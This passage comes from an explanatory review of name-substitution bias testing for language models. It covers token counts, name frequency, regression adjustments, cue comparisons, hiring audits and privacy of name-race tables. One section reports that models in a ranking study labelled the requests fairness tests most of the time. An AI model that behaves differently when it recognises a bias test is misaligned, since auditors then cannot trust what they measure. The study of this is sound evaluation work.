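The odds for Black names are about 0.24 times those for White names. After Nayeem and Rafiei adjusted for length, number of bearers and gender, the ratio was 0.42, still far from equality. The remaining gap may reflect how often each name appears in the text that developers used, which a voter register does not record.

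### Separating token count from race and gender

In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) tested whether the number of tokens in a name affects a model's answers separately from race and gender. They sorted 686 names by race or ethnicity (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian), gender, and whether the name had one, two or three tokens. This gave 24 subgroups of up to 30 names each. Their main model was BERT, which dates from 2018.

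The questions came from Social IQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations in which a person's name should not affect the answer. An and Rudinger used a program to write new wrong answers, which produced about 4.8 million questions. They then measured how often wrong answers containing a particular word fooled BERT when a particular name was in the question:

success rate = wrong answers with the word that fooled BERT ÷ all wrong answers with the word

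For the word "violent" and the name Nichelle, 183 of 5,457 wrong answers succeeded, or about 3.4%. The researchers calculated this rate for 736 words, so each name had a profile of 736 success rates.

They compared the subgroups two at a time. For each subgroup, they averaged three randomly chosen profiles to get a centre, and assigned every name to the centre closer to its profile. If BERT treated the two subgroups alike, about half the assignments would be correct. To find out how often chance alone would produce equally accurate assignments, they shuffled the names between the subgroups 10,000 times.

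In most comparisons, nearly all the assignments were correct. The method perfectly separated Black women's names from White women's names when every name was a single token, so race mattered even with gender and token count held fixed. Token count also mattered within a single group, since the method could distinguish Black women's names with one token from those with three. Gender usually made a difference too, but the method could not separate single-token Asian men's names from single-token Asian women's names. The results for two other models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, were similar but weaker.

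High accuracy in this test means that BERT responds to two sets of names in consistently different ways. It does not measure how large the differences are or which names get worse results. Names with fewer tokens tend to appear more often in training text, and An and Rudinger did not hold frequency fixed, so frequency may explain some of the apparent effect of token count.

Nayeem and Rafiei tested newer models with 200 pairs of names. Each pair had one single-token name and one name split into several tokens. Both names came from the same racial and gender group and had similar lengths and numbers of bearers. The researchers put the names into otherwise identical patient notes and applications for fellowships, jobs and loans, then measured the probability that three small models gave to different adjectives partway through their calculations. Words such as "excellent" for a fellowship applicant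 or "worried" for a patient got 2 to 3 percentage points more probability with single-token names than with split names.

By the end of the calculation, however, the difference for fellowships had shrunk, and the differences for jobs and patients had reversed. Token count is therefore linked to differences inside these models, but a tester cannot assume that single-token names will get better results. The researchers do not claim that the tokens cause the differences, since the paired names may have appeared in the training text at different rates.

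### Rare names and famous people

Before today's chatbots existed, researchers had found that language models treat rare names differently from common ones. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, found that a model's internal representation of an uncommon name changes less from one sentence to another, because the model has learned the name from only a few contexts. *Examining the Causal Impact of First Names on Language Models* (2023) found that rarer names led to different predictions from common ones. White men's names are the most frequent in the training text, so a comparison of White men with any other group is likely to also involve a difference in name frequency.

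A famous person can make a name frequent in text even if few people have it. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) prompted several early language models with first names and looked at which word each model predicted next. After "Donald" alone, the largest version of GPT-2 assigned "Trump" a probability of 70.8%. The probability rose to 99% when the name followed "A new report from CNN says that", and was still 34.1% after "I want to introduce you to my best friend".

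The association also affected what the models wrote and how they answered questions. When GPT-2 continued the words "Donald is a", its texts had an average negativity score of 0.55, compared with 0.33 for the average name. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the names of two people in reading-comprehension questions. For one version of RoBERTa, the swap changed 9.8% of the answers overall and 34.6% of those involving the name Hillary.

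A single name associated with a famous person can noticeably change the result for a short list, and matching names by how many people have them does not prevent this. In the 1990 census, Hillary was the 788th most common female name and Richard the seventh most common male name. But in the news data that Shwartz and colleagues used, Hillary Clinton was mentioned more than six times as often as Richard Nixon.

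The strength of these associations depended on the training text. GPT-2's predecessor, trained on fiction, rarely completed the names of people in the news. Newer models can still connect names with famous people, and *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) uses this to predict nationality by prompting a model for well-known people with the same or a similar name.

### Names that are also words

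Names such as Major and Said have other meanings in English. In the tests of masking software by Mansfield and colleagues, the products missed first names like these 42% of the time and other first names 24% of the time. Suppose a product has these two miss rates whatever group a name belongs to, and that such names make up 30% of one list and 10% of another:

first list: 0.30 × 42% + 0.70 × 24% = 29.4%

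second list: 0.10 × 42% + 0.90 × 24% = 25.8%

The gap is 3.6 percentage points, although the product does not take race into account. For comparison, Amazon's product had a gap of two points between Black and White names from New York's birth records.

Having another meaning made a name more likely to be missed in some groups than in others, and the effect was especially large for Black-associated names. The products missed Joy, an Asian-associated name, 60% less often than Blessing, a Black-associated one, and they missed Georgia 25% less often than Egypt. Using the same proportion of such names on each list would therefore not have removed the whole gap.

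Name length can also pass for a group effect. The products were best at detecting names of six or seven letters and did worse on shorter ones. Nearly all the Asian and Pacific Islander names that they missed most often had two letters, and several of these, such as In, Do and So, are also common English words. But at almost every length, the products still missed Asian and Pacific Islander names more often than White or Hispanic names.

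Models may have trouble recognising a name even if it only resembles a word. Pham and colleagues found that GPT-5 recognised 87% of the names that were one letter away from a place name, but only 12% of those one letter away from the name of a mineral. Models generally recognised names resembling those of companies or bacteria more easily when the names had more search results. But among names resembling those of minerals, most models did slightly worse on the most common ones.

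These problems also depend on the language of the test. In Arabic, many place names are also ordinary words. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that models were worst at recognising Arabic place names that were single tokens, especially when the token was also an ordinary word. Splitting a name into pieces seems to help in this case. Language also made a large difference for people's names. Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, recognised 63% of Arab women's names and 77% of Western women's names in Arabic texts, but at least 99% of both in English translations of those texts.

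Individual characters in Chinese names can cause a similar problem. In *Characterizing Bias*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to choose one employee from ten mainland Chinese and ten Taiwanese names. The models tended to favour the Taiwanese names, apparently because of a bias towards particular characters and the way their tokenizers split the names. The mainland list had only 44 different given names, compared with 130 on the Taiwanese list, so a bias for or against a few characters could have a large effect on the mainland result.

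### Gender, age, popularity and race in one test

*Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, compares several of these influences directly. Its fill-in-the-blank test used 30 sentences, such as one about a person celebrating a 45th birthday. The names came from the 500 most popular for each sex among Americans born in the 1980s and the 2010s. Half of the name pairs matched in sex but came from different decades, and the other half combined a man's and a woman's name from the same decade.

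The abstract mentions six models, but the results cover five, with 60,000 responses from each. All five are small, and the paper is inconsistent about which versions of Llama and Gemma it tested.

The researchers used a regression to estimate how each difference between the two names affected the choice:

log-odds of choosing the second name = order effect + b₁ × difference in gender + b₂ × difference in age + b₃ × difference in popularity + b₄ × difference in race + other terms

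A positive number in the table means the model favoured names with the property at the top of the column, and a number further from zero means a stronger preference.

| Model | Male | Older | More popular | More White-associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | −0.44 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Qwen | −0.49 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Llama | −0.25 | −0.07 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| Gemma | −0.58 | 0.34 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
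| Mistral | −0.79 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

The average absolute value is 0.51 for gender, 0.34 for age, 0.29 for popularity and 0.12 for race. Only three of the five models favoured White-associated names in this regression. The order of the options had a larger effect than any property of the names, since the odds of choosing the first name were between about 2.5 to 1 and 22 to 1.

These results do not show that race generally matters less than gender or age. The researchers deliberately varied gender and decade, but race varied only by chance, and a list of the country's most popular names probably has few that are distinctively Black. The ranking also depends on the scales used to measure popularity and race. The finding that gender, age and popularity can all affect a choice between names is more useful to testers. If the Black names on a test's lists suggest younger people than the White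 names do, as Johfre found with Bertrand and Mullainathan's names, a preference for names that suggest older people would look like a preference for White names.

Token count had no visible effect on which names the models chose, so the researchers left it out of the regression. Very popular names probably vary little in their number of tokens, which would make an effect hard to detect, so this result does not necessarily contradict An and Rudinger.

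### Matching and regression

One remedy is to match the lists, by choosing names from each group that are alike in their other properties. Nayeem and Rafiei used this formula to measure how poorly two names match:

mismatch = |difference in log(number of bearers)| + 0.25 × |difference in letters| + 1.5 × |difference in racial share| + 1.5 × |difference in gender share| + 0.25 if the first letters differ

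Suppose two names have 1,000 and 1,200 bearers, five and six letters, racial shares of 0.90 and 0.86, gender shares of 0.99 and 0.97, and the same first letter. Their mismatch is 0.52, the sum of 0.18 for bearers (using natural logarithms), 0.25 for length, 0.06 for racial share and 0.03 for gender share. Nayeem and Rafiei paired names within the same group, but a tester could use a similar formula to pair Black names with White ones, adding terms for token count and for any other meanings the names have. The weights are a matter of judgement.

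Matching names by token count can leave very few. An and Rudinger wanted 30 names in each subgroup, but with the tokenizers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 they found only 12 single-token names for Black women and eight for Hispanic women. Such names are unusual for their group, so a result based on them may not hold for the group's other names. Lists that match for one model may not match for another. For example, BERT's tokenizer keeps "Nancy" whole, but GPT-2's splits it into "N" and "ancy".

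Regression lets a tester keep all the names and estimate the effect of each property. For masking software, the equation could be:

miss rate = a + b × group + c × log(frequency) + d × length + e × other meaning + error

Here b is the gap that remains between groups once the other properties are held fixed. In the example where 30% of one group's names and 10% of the other's are also words, b would be zero and e would be 18 percentage points. The equation assumes that having another meaning is equally harmful in every group, which was not true of the products that Mansfield and colleagues tested. A tester can add a term that lets the harm differ between groups.

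Regression cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the group if the lists do not overlap in length. This happens, for example, when every name on one list has two letters and every name on the other has six. Both methods adjust only for properties that the tester can measure. Developers seldom publish their training text, so testers usually have to estimate a name's frequency in it from population records or other collections of text.

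### When not to adjust

Whether to adjust depends on whether the tester wants to know why a gap exists or who is harmed by it. Suppose 30% of the people in one group have two-letter names and nobody in another group does. If the software misses half of all two-letter names and 20% of other names, the groups' miss rates are:

first group: 0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 20% = 29%

second group: 20%

After adjustment for length, the gap is zero, so a developer can conclude that the software has a problem with short names and does not respond to the group itself. But the first group's members still have their names exposed more often, so the unadjusted gap of nine points is the right measure of the burden on them. An and Rudinger likewise write that even if token count were the main cause of unequal treatment, knowing this would not resolve the concerns about fairness, though it might help developers find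 a technical solution.

The unadjusted gap correctly measures the burden on a group only if the tester weights each name by the share of the group that has it. Otherwise, a list with too many short names would exaggerate the harm.

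## Whether tests with names agree with tests that signal the group in other ways

A language model might infer a person's race or sex from their name, an outright statement of their background, a dialect common in one community, or details in earlier messages. If the model responds to the group itself, all of these cues should change its answers in much the same way. If they don't, results from tests with names may not apply to the other cues.

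### Four cues for the same questions

Tonneau and colleagues compared cues for race and gender using 14.8 million prompts about Black and White men and women in the United States. The prompts asked for advice, such as whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to request, or whether an employer was breaking the law. The researchers chose questions whose right answer does not depend on race or gender, so any difference between groups counts as bias. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and two small models that anyone can download, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, answered with "yes", "no" or a dollar figure.

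The name cue was a short note before the question that gave the user's first name, such as Tyrone, in the style of a chatbot's stored memory. The explicit cue was a similar note saying, for example, that the user was a Black male. The third cue was an earlier conversation placed before the question, taken from CAD or PRISM, two collections of chats that record the participants' race and gender. The fourth cue, dialect, signalled only race. GPT-5 nano translated the questions into African American Vernacular English, which many Black Americans speak. In one question, "I have had" became "I done had". A native speaker checked all 546 translated pieces and corrected two.

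The researchers then measured how far each cue moved the answer to each question:

shift = average answer with the cue − average answer with no cue

They correlated these shifts across thousands of questions. A correlation of 1 means that two cues shift the answers to each question in the same direction and in proportion, and 0 means that their effects are unrelated.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
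|---|---|
| Two name lists, same race | 0.99 |
| Two collections of chat histories, same race | 0.92 |
| Names and stated race, same race | 0.84 |
| Chat histories and other cues, same race | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues, same race | 0.49 |
| Black names and White names | 0.99 |
| Black users' and White users' chat histories | 0.99 |
| Statements that the user is Black and that the user is White | 0.89 |

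The three name lists agreed almost perfectly, although no name appears on all three. Stated race had fairly similar effects to names, while dialect had quite different ones. The correlation between the effects of dialect and names is probably too low, though, because random variation in a model's answers lowers it. Each question has only one dialect version, so this variation is not reduced by averaging, as it is over the 100 Black names.

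### Why agreement between name lists proves little

The correlation of 0.99 between lists does not strongly support tests with names, because the correlation between Black names and White names was also about 0.99. The effects of names on the answers were almost as similar across groups as within a group.

Both figures could have the same cause, which is that giving a model any name at all changes its answers. Suppose this common effect varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the effect specific to each list varies with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the specific effects of two lists are completely unrelated, the correlation between the lists is still:

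10² ÷ (10² + 1²) = 0.99

Two lists of Black names could therefore agree almost perfectly even if their racial signals had unrelated effects. Agreement is also higher because all the shifts are calculated by subtracting the same no-cue answers. Those answers came from three runs per question, or one for GPT-5.2, so their random errors affect every shift in the same way.

If three lists give the same result, a few odd names probably did not cause it. To show that the names measure a response to race, a tester would also need Black and White names to have different effects, and here they barely did. The models may treat Black and White users alike on most of these questions, in which case any cue would produce little difference. But the correlation was lower for stated race (0.89), which suggests that the models respond somewhat more to race when a prompt mentions it directly.

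### How often the models inferred a user's race

Names might also fail to separate the groups because a model does not connect them with race. Tonneau and colleagues gave each model the same prompts again and asked it to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The table shows how often each model chose "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

| Cue | GPT-5.2 (%) | Llama 3.1 (%) | OLMo 2 (%) |
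|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.3 | 99.4 | 65.1 |
| Names from Rosenman and colleagues | 35.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Names from Tzioumis | 11.9 | 4.7 | 0 |
| Names from Elder and Hayes | 8.6 | 4.7 | 0 |
| Dialect | 9.7 | 14.5 | 0 |
| Chat history (CAD) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Chat history (PRISM) | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0 |

Even with the most recognisable list, GPT-5.2 inferred that the user was Black only about a third of the time, while participants in Gaddis's survey read Black first names as Black 75% of the time. The differences between lists are understandable, since Rosenman and colleagues' list includes Jamarcus and Quanisha, and the list from Tzioumis's mortgage table includes Percy and Minnie.

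These figures are further evidence that race contributed little to the agreement between lists. GPT-5.2 inferred "Black" about four times as often from one list as from another, but the lists changed the answers in nearly the same way.

As with human readers, a test measures a smaller gap when the model often fails to recognize the group. If the model recognizes it only 8.6% of the time, the test would show at most about a twelfth of any change the model makes only for users it takes to be Black.

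A model's guess about a user's race does not fully show what influences its advice. OLMo 2 never classified a dialect prompt as coming from a Black user, but dialect produced larger racial gaps in its advice than in the other two models' advice. OLMo 2 may have responded to the wording alone. In a regression on inferred race, intended race and the prompt's reading level, reading level significantly predicted the answers for every model and type of advice.

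### When cues disagree about who is favoured

To compare the groups, Tonneau and colleagues calculated a ratio for each cue:

ratio = average outcome with the Black cue ÷ average outcome with the White cue

The outcome is the share of "yes" answers for medical advice and the recommended amount for salaries. A ratio above 1 means a higher outcome for Black users. Questions in dialect were compared with the originals in standard English, which don't specifically signal that the user is White.

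The researchers counted a reversal when two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. They also counted how many cues disagreed with the most common of three possible conclusions: that the model favoured Black users, favoured White users or treated both alike.

| Advice | Model | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | Reversal | Cues that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
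| Medical | GPT-5.2 | 0.993 | 1.077 | Yes | 5 of 8 |
| Medical | Llama 3.1 | 0.983 | 1.025 | Yes | 1 of 8 |
| Medical | OLMo 2 | 1.001 | 1.075 | No | 0 of 8 |
| Legal | GPT-5.2 | 0.959 | 1.024 | Yes | 3 of 7 |
| Legal | Llama 3.1 | 0.950 | 1.000 | Yes | 1 of 8 |
| Legal | OLMo 2 | 0.984 | 1.063 | Yes | 5 of 8 |
| Salary | GPT-5.2 | 0.999 | 1.018 | Yes | 3 of 8 |
| Salary | Llama 3.1 | 0.994 | 1.015 | Yes | 1 of 8 |
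| Salary | OLMo 2 | 0.920 | 1.006 | Yes | 4 of 8 |

Reversals occurred in eight of the nine cases for race and eight of the nine for gender. Some are too small to matter. With up to a million prompts for each cue, a test can distinguish a ratio of 0.999 from one slightly above 1. GPT-5.2's legal advice is a more serious case, because Black users appear to get about 4% fewer favourable answers when tested with one cue and 2% more with another.

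Overall, testing with a single cue led to a different conclusion from the most common one 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. This rarely happened with names, and never for gender, whereas it happened with dialect in six of the nine cases for race. These results offer only limited reassurance about tests with names, because three of the seven or eight cues in each comparison were name lists, which nearly always agree with one another and so strongly influenced which conclusion was most common. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing with several cues and reporting each result and the range.

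### Names and stated identity in two other studies

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, reached a similar conclusion with seven mostly older models and 1,666 questions. They signalled the user's gender, race or age in six ways. Four of these placed a name or an explicit statement in either the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, or the user's message. The other two used chat histories, one set from real people and one written by language models.

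Weeber and colleagues found correlations between cues of 0.91 to 0.96, higher than those Tonneau and colleagues found. The results may not conflict, because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, without subtracting the answers given with no cue. Much of the agreement therefore comes from the questions, since a severe symptom calls for a doctor whatever the cue.

The number of significant differences between groups is more informative. The team tested 24 combinations of a task and a characteristic, such as medical advice and gender. Names in the system prompt produced significant differences in one combination, real chat histories in nine, and explicit statements in the user's message in 20. The single result for names is weak evidence that they had any effect, because 24 tests at the team's 1% significance level have about a one in four or five chance of producing at least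 one false positive.

Weeber and colleagues found almost no bias when they put names in the system prompt, but found it nearly everywhere when they stated the user's group explicitly. They suspect that explicit statements exaggerate the problem, because a model may assume that a user who mentions their race wants an answer tailored to it. They consider real chat histories the most natural cue, but names were still a poor substitute for them. Histories revealed differences in nine combinations, and another cue revealed exactly the same differences in only two of those.

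Names also cannot signal every group. The team used unisex names to represent a non-binary identity and found no significant gender differences, but did find differences with explicit statements. For example, the models could be more than five percentage points less accurate for non-binary users than for men when judging who was at fault in posts from a Reddit forum.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* also compared names with stated identity. The researchers suspected that stating a patient's race might make a model's bias less visible, so that only names would reveal it. They gave four openly available models six cases of acute pain. With either cue, no difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In a follow-up with 24 configurations of 17 models, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction.

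The two cues therefore agreed, but the agreement is more informative for pain ratings than for treatment. The results ruled out differences in ratings larger than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. For opioid decisions, the first experiment could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. The White male reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another.

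### Opposite biases in different occupations

A cue can also seem to have no effect because its effects cancel out. Researchers at Bocconi University had six language models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, then studied how models assessed them. They published the results as *Automating inequality?* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026. Their registered plan, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass et al., 2024), was to tell a model that the job seeker was a woman or a man, or to say nothing about gender.

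According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), stated gender and names did not always produce the same pattern, and the results varied by model. The average gap between men and women in screening scores was close to zero.

Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, explains in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that the near-zero average hid opposite biases, with the models penalising women in occupations with few women and men in occupations with few men. In the most segregated occupations, the gap in scores was about 2.7%. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a female candidate was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening. Telling the models to be neutral had almost no effect, but telling them to favour women raised women's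 scores by more than 20%.

The occupations in a test can therefore determine its result. Suppose women's scores are 2.7% lower in one half of the jobs and 2.7% higher in the other half:

average gap = 0.5 × (−2.7%) + 0.5 × 2.7% = 0

A tester who sampled only the first half would report a bias against women, and one who sampled only the second half would report a bias in their favour, even if both used the same names and model.

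Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a similar pattern with synthetic Mexican CVs. A woman's CV scored higher for a truck-driving job when they presented the candidate as a man, and a man's CV scored higher for nursing when they presented him as a woman. They changed the name and the stated gender together, so their experiment cannot show whether either cue alone would have changed the scores.

### Why audits of decisions have disagreed

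Audits that use names have reached conflicting conclusions. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tested a model on 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve an insurance claim, both stating people's groups outright and signalling them with names. They found that the model favoured women and minorities. In *What's in a Name? Auditing Large Language Models for Race and Gender Bias*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) used 42 prompt templates and found that models gave less advantageous advice about people with names associated with women and racial minorities. Names associated with Black women had the worst outcomes.

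Both results come from models that developers have long since replaced, but later work has not found a consistent direction either. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarises a hiring experiment in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. A test that reported only an overall gap between Black and White applicants could miss this pattern.

Changes in the models may explain part of the conflict. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 24,024 pairs of résumés with Black and White names for each of 14 models and found that the racial gap reversed between older and newer models. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) studied 29 models and 177 occupations. It concludes that alignment, the training that makes a model follow instructions and its developer's rules, makes race, gender and disability matter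 more in hiring decisions.

Lukk proposed another explanation in 2026 in *FairFund-Bench*, a test in which models allocate charitable aid. The models favoured minority applicants when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some of the same groups when they ranked appeals side by side. If this happened generally, two auditors could reach opposite conclusions because one asked for ratings and the other for rankings.

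### Testing whether the format causes the conflict

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to two openly available models (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three commercial ones (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra). For each field, they combined each of 12 invented profiles from Morla and colleagues' test with 40 names from Elder and Hayes's collection. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time with ties allowed.

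The researchers planned 36 comparisons of Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names, and of women's names with men's, across three fields and three formats. None was significant after correction for multiple tests, and the reversal did not appear.

In hiring, applications with Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than those with White names (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092), and the gap in lending was almost the same. Black names may therefore have a small, consistent advantage in ratings, but it hardly affected decisions. The models shortlisted 56% of job applicants, and the rate for Black names was 0.2 percentage points lower (interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher).

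Vohra and Ravikiran also state how small an effect their test could detect. The usual calculation gives the smallest effect that a single test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of finding:

smallest detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

For hiring ratings, the standard error was 0.023 points, so the limit is 0.064.

| Outcome | Smallest detectable effect | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
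| Hiring, rating | 0.064 points | 0.05 |
| Hiring, ranking | 0.251 positions | 0.22 |
| Hiring, ranking with added data | 0.074 positions | 0.07 |
| Hiring, yes or no | 0.467 percentage points | 0.01 |
| Lending, rating | 0.042 points | 0.04 |
| Lending, ranking | 0.132 positions | 0.12 |
| Triage, rating | 0.026 points | 0.02 |
| Triage, ranking | 0.232 positions | 0.21 |

These limits ignore the correction for 36 tests. If only one of the 36 effects were real, its p-value would have to fall below 0.05 ÷ 36, or about 0.0014. That replaces 1.96 in the formula with about 3.2 and raises the limit for hiring ratings to 0.093 points. Lukk's published rating advantage for Black applicants was 0.090, so a real effect of that size could easily have been non-significant after the correction.

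Better evidence comes from a separate test of whether the data can rule out effects as large as the published ones. In hiring, the data can rule them out, but only barely for ratings, where the advantage for Black names is at most 0.084 points. After the researchers added 600 sets of four applications, they could also rule out a ranking penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 positions, which is below the largest penalty Lukk reported, 0.067. The lending and triage data are too imprecise to rule out a ranking penalty of 0.067.

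The researchers also planted gaps in the triage rankings to see whether their method would recover them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 positions at 0.48 and one of 0.25 at 0.19. It estimated a gap of 0.10 at 0.08, but the interval included zero, so the method could not reliably detect gaps of the size in dispute.

### Effects of the test itself

In some of the ranking tests, the four applications were identical except for the names, and the models gave all four the same rank every time. When asked to say in their own words what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are a response to near-identical applications rather than a sign of a hidden preference. This format therefore cannot show how models treat different groups.

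Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on sets in which the applications also differed in quality. The models described only 2% of these sets as fairness tests, and none of the single applications, which are the usual format for a name-substitution test. But when the researchers offered "a test of fairness" as one of five answers, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised sets and 74% of similar sets with no demographic contrast. Listing the option seems to have suggested the answer, so this measure probably overstates how often models detect a test.

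The order of the applications mattered as much as any group difference. The application listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049, but these estimates are too uncertain to say that position matters more. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, also examines position effects in models that compare CVs. A tester can cancel such an effect by putting each group in each position equally often, as Bone and colleagues did.

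A test can easily create a racial gap by mistake, as one of Vohra and Ravikiran's own checks did. When they reworded the instructions, ratings for applications with Black names appeared to fall by 0.32 points, but the check had happened to assign Black names to weaker applications. When they compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect of the wording was only −0.01 points.

A weak racial signal from the names could also have contributed to their null results, and they did not check which race the models inferred. Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 inferred "Black" from only 8.6% of prompts with Black names from the same collection, although they used a different selection of names and an older model.

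### What a fixed text leaves out

A name-substitution test compares two people who send exactly the same text. In practice, people in different groups also write differently and ask about different things, and a system can treat them unequally for either reason. The average outcome for a group depends on its whole mix of requests:

group average = sum over all requests of P(request | group) × outcome for that request and name

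A name test changes only the last term. Suppose a chatbot gives good answers to 90% of requests in standard English and 80% of requests in African American Vernacular English, and ignores names entirely. If 30% of Black users' requests and 1% of White users' requests are in the dialect, the averages are:

Black users: 0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 90% = 87%

White users: 0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 90% = 89.9%

The gap is 2.9 percentage points, but a name test would show no gap. This concern is realistic because Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that language models make racially biased decisions about people based on their dialect alone.

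A text's wording can also indicate gender after the name is removed. In the Bocconi study, a classifier identified the intended gender of 81% of the AI-written résumés after the researchers had removed direct references to it. If a job seeker has a chatbot write a résumé, the chatbot may word it differently for a woman than for a man, and a second model may then score that wording differently. A test that changes only the name on a finished résumé would miss this. OpenAI's chatbot study has a similar limit, because it compared answers to the same request under different names.

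Testing with people's real conversations would capture these differences but make it harder to say which are unfair. Chat histories in the study by Tonneau and colleagues were several times longer than the questions that followed, and much more positive in tone. Neplenbroek and colleagues later found that the topic of an earlier conversation is an important predictor of the advice a model gives. If women ask about nurses' salaries more often than men do, and men ask more often about engineers' salaries, even a model that treats every user alike should give the two groups different answers on average.

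## How far aggregate name lists protect privacy, and what the alternatives cost

Testing a system with people's real conversations or job applications requires a record of each person's group. If the record also includes names, anyone who obtains the file can look up a person's race or list everyone of one race. According to *What is special category data?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, information that reveals racial or ethnic origin gets extra legal protection because using it is more likely to expose people to discrimination. These specially protected categories do not include sex, but a record of gender reassignment may qualify if it reveals something about a person's health.

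Deleting the names may not be enough to protect privacy. Mansfield and colleagues cite the case of William Weld, a governor of Massachusetts whose medical records were in a dataset with the names removed. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified his records by matching other details in the dataset with a public list of voters.

### What a table of counts removes

A table of counts has no rows for individuals. Suppose a file lists 40 people called Denise, of whom 25 are Black and 15 are White. The published table has one row for Denise, with a count of 40 and a Black share of 62.5%. Someone who knows that a certain Denise is in the file can estimate the probability that she is Black, but cannot find out which race she reported.

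This protection fails when everyone with a name gave the same answer, as the applicants called Takashi did in the mortgage table. Anyone who knows that a particular Takashi is among them also knows his answer. The same is true of every name in Tzioumis's table with fewer than 30 bearers. The harm is usually slight, since people who know a man called Takashi would probably have guessed his answer anyway.

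The table also helps people guess the race of someone named Takashi who never applied for a mortgage. No safeguard for the people in the data can prevent this, because the guess relies on the general pattern linking names to race, not on anyone's record.

### Minimum counts

Publishers reduce the risk to individuals by leaving out names with few bearers. The higher the minimum, the less one person's answer can affect a published row. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) includes only names with at least 25 bearers, while other publishers set minimums from 5 to 100.

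| Source | Smallest count shown | One person's share of the smallest row | Why people gave the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | 100 | 1% | To answer the census |
| Rosenman and colleagues | 25 | 4% | To register to vote |
| Tzioumis | 15 if all are in one group, otherwise 30 | 7% | To apply for a mortgage |
| New York City birth records | 10 | 10% | To register a birth |
| Social Security Administration | 5 | 20% | To get a Social Security card |

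The Census Bureau states that its name tables do not identify any specific individual, which is easier to believe of these tables than of the other name lists. The Bureau includes only names with a count of at least 100, a minimum it had already used for *Most Popular Surnames in the United States* (2016). It also publishes only national counts, with no combinations of first and last names or of race and sex.

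The Census Bureau publishes only last names held by a minimum number of people, which excludes most names. The 2020 census recorded 7.8 million different last names, according to Newsday, and the Bureau published 156,621 of them, or 2%. These cover about 90% of residents. The other 10%, roughly 33 million people, share about 7.6 million last names, an average of four or five people per name. Publishing the racial makeup of each of these rarer names would come close to publishing individual records.

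People whose names fall below the minimum are also missing from any fairness test based on the table. In the voter files that Dasanaike and Imai checked, they were more often Asian or Hispanic than White. A publisher that raises the minimum to protect privacy therefore makes the tests less complete, especially for those groups. New York's minimum also removes rows, which can mislead a tester about a name's association with a group but stops a neighbour from knowing for certain which ethnicity a girl's mother reported.

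### Records collected for other purposes

None of the people in these tables agreed to help test software. This objection is weakest for the mortgage data, because the government collects applicants' race partly to detect discrimination, and a fairness test has much the same aim.

American states differ on how freely others may reuse their birth, death and voter records, which is partly why Tzioumis decided against using state records. Many states share birth and death records only with health authorities, and many others release only counts that leave out rare names. Most states restrict the use of their voter data, do not record voters' race, or both.

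Florida and North Carolina make individual voter records available with names and self-reported race. Real names with self-reported race are therefore less scarce in the United States than Mansfield and colleagues suggest, at least for the groups that are numerous in those states. The privacy argument still applies, because a voter whose record is public has not agreed to appear in a test of hiring software. A table of counts keeps individual voters out of the test, but they haven't consented to that use of their data either. The lack of consent seems a minor problem when the counts are large and the tester invents the people, but a more serious one when someone uses the table to guess the race of real people.

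### Invented people who share a name with real ones

An invented applicant may have the same name as living people. If first names and surnames were independent of each other, the expected number of adults with a given full name would be:

expected namesakes = number of adults × share with the first name × share with the surname

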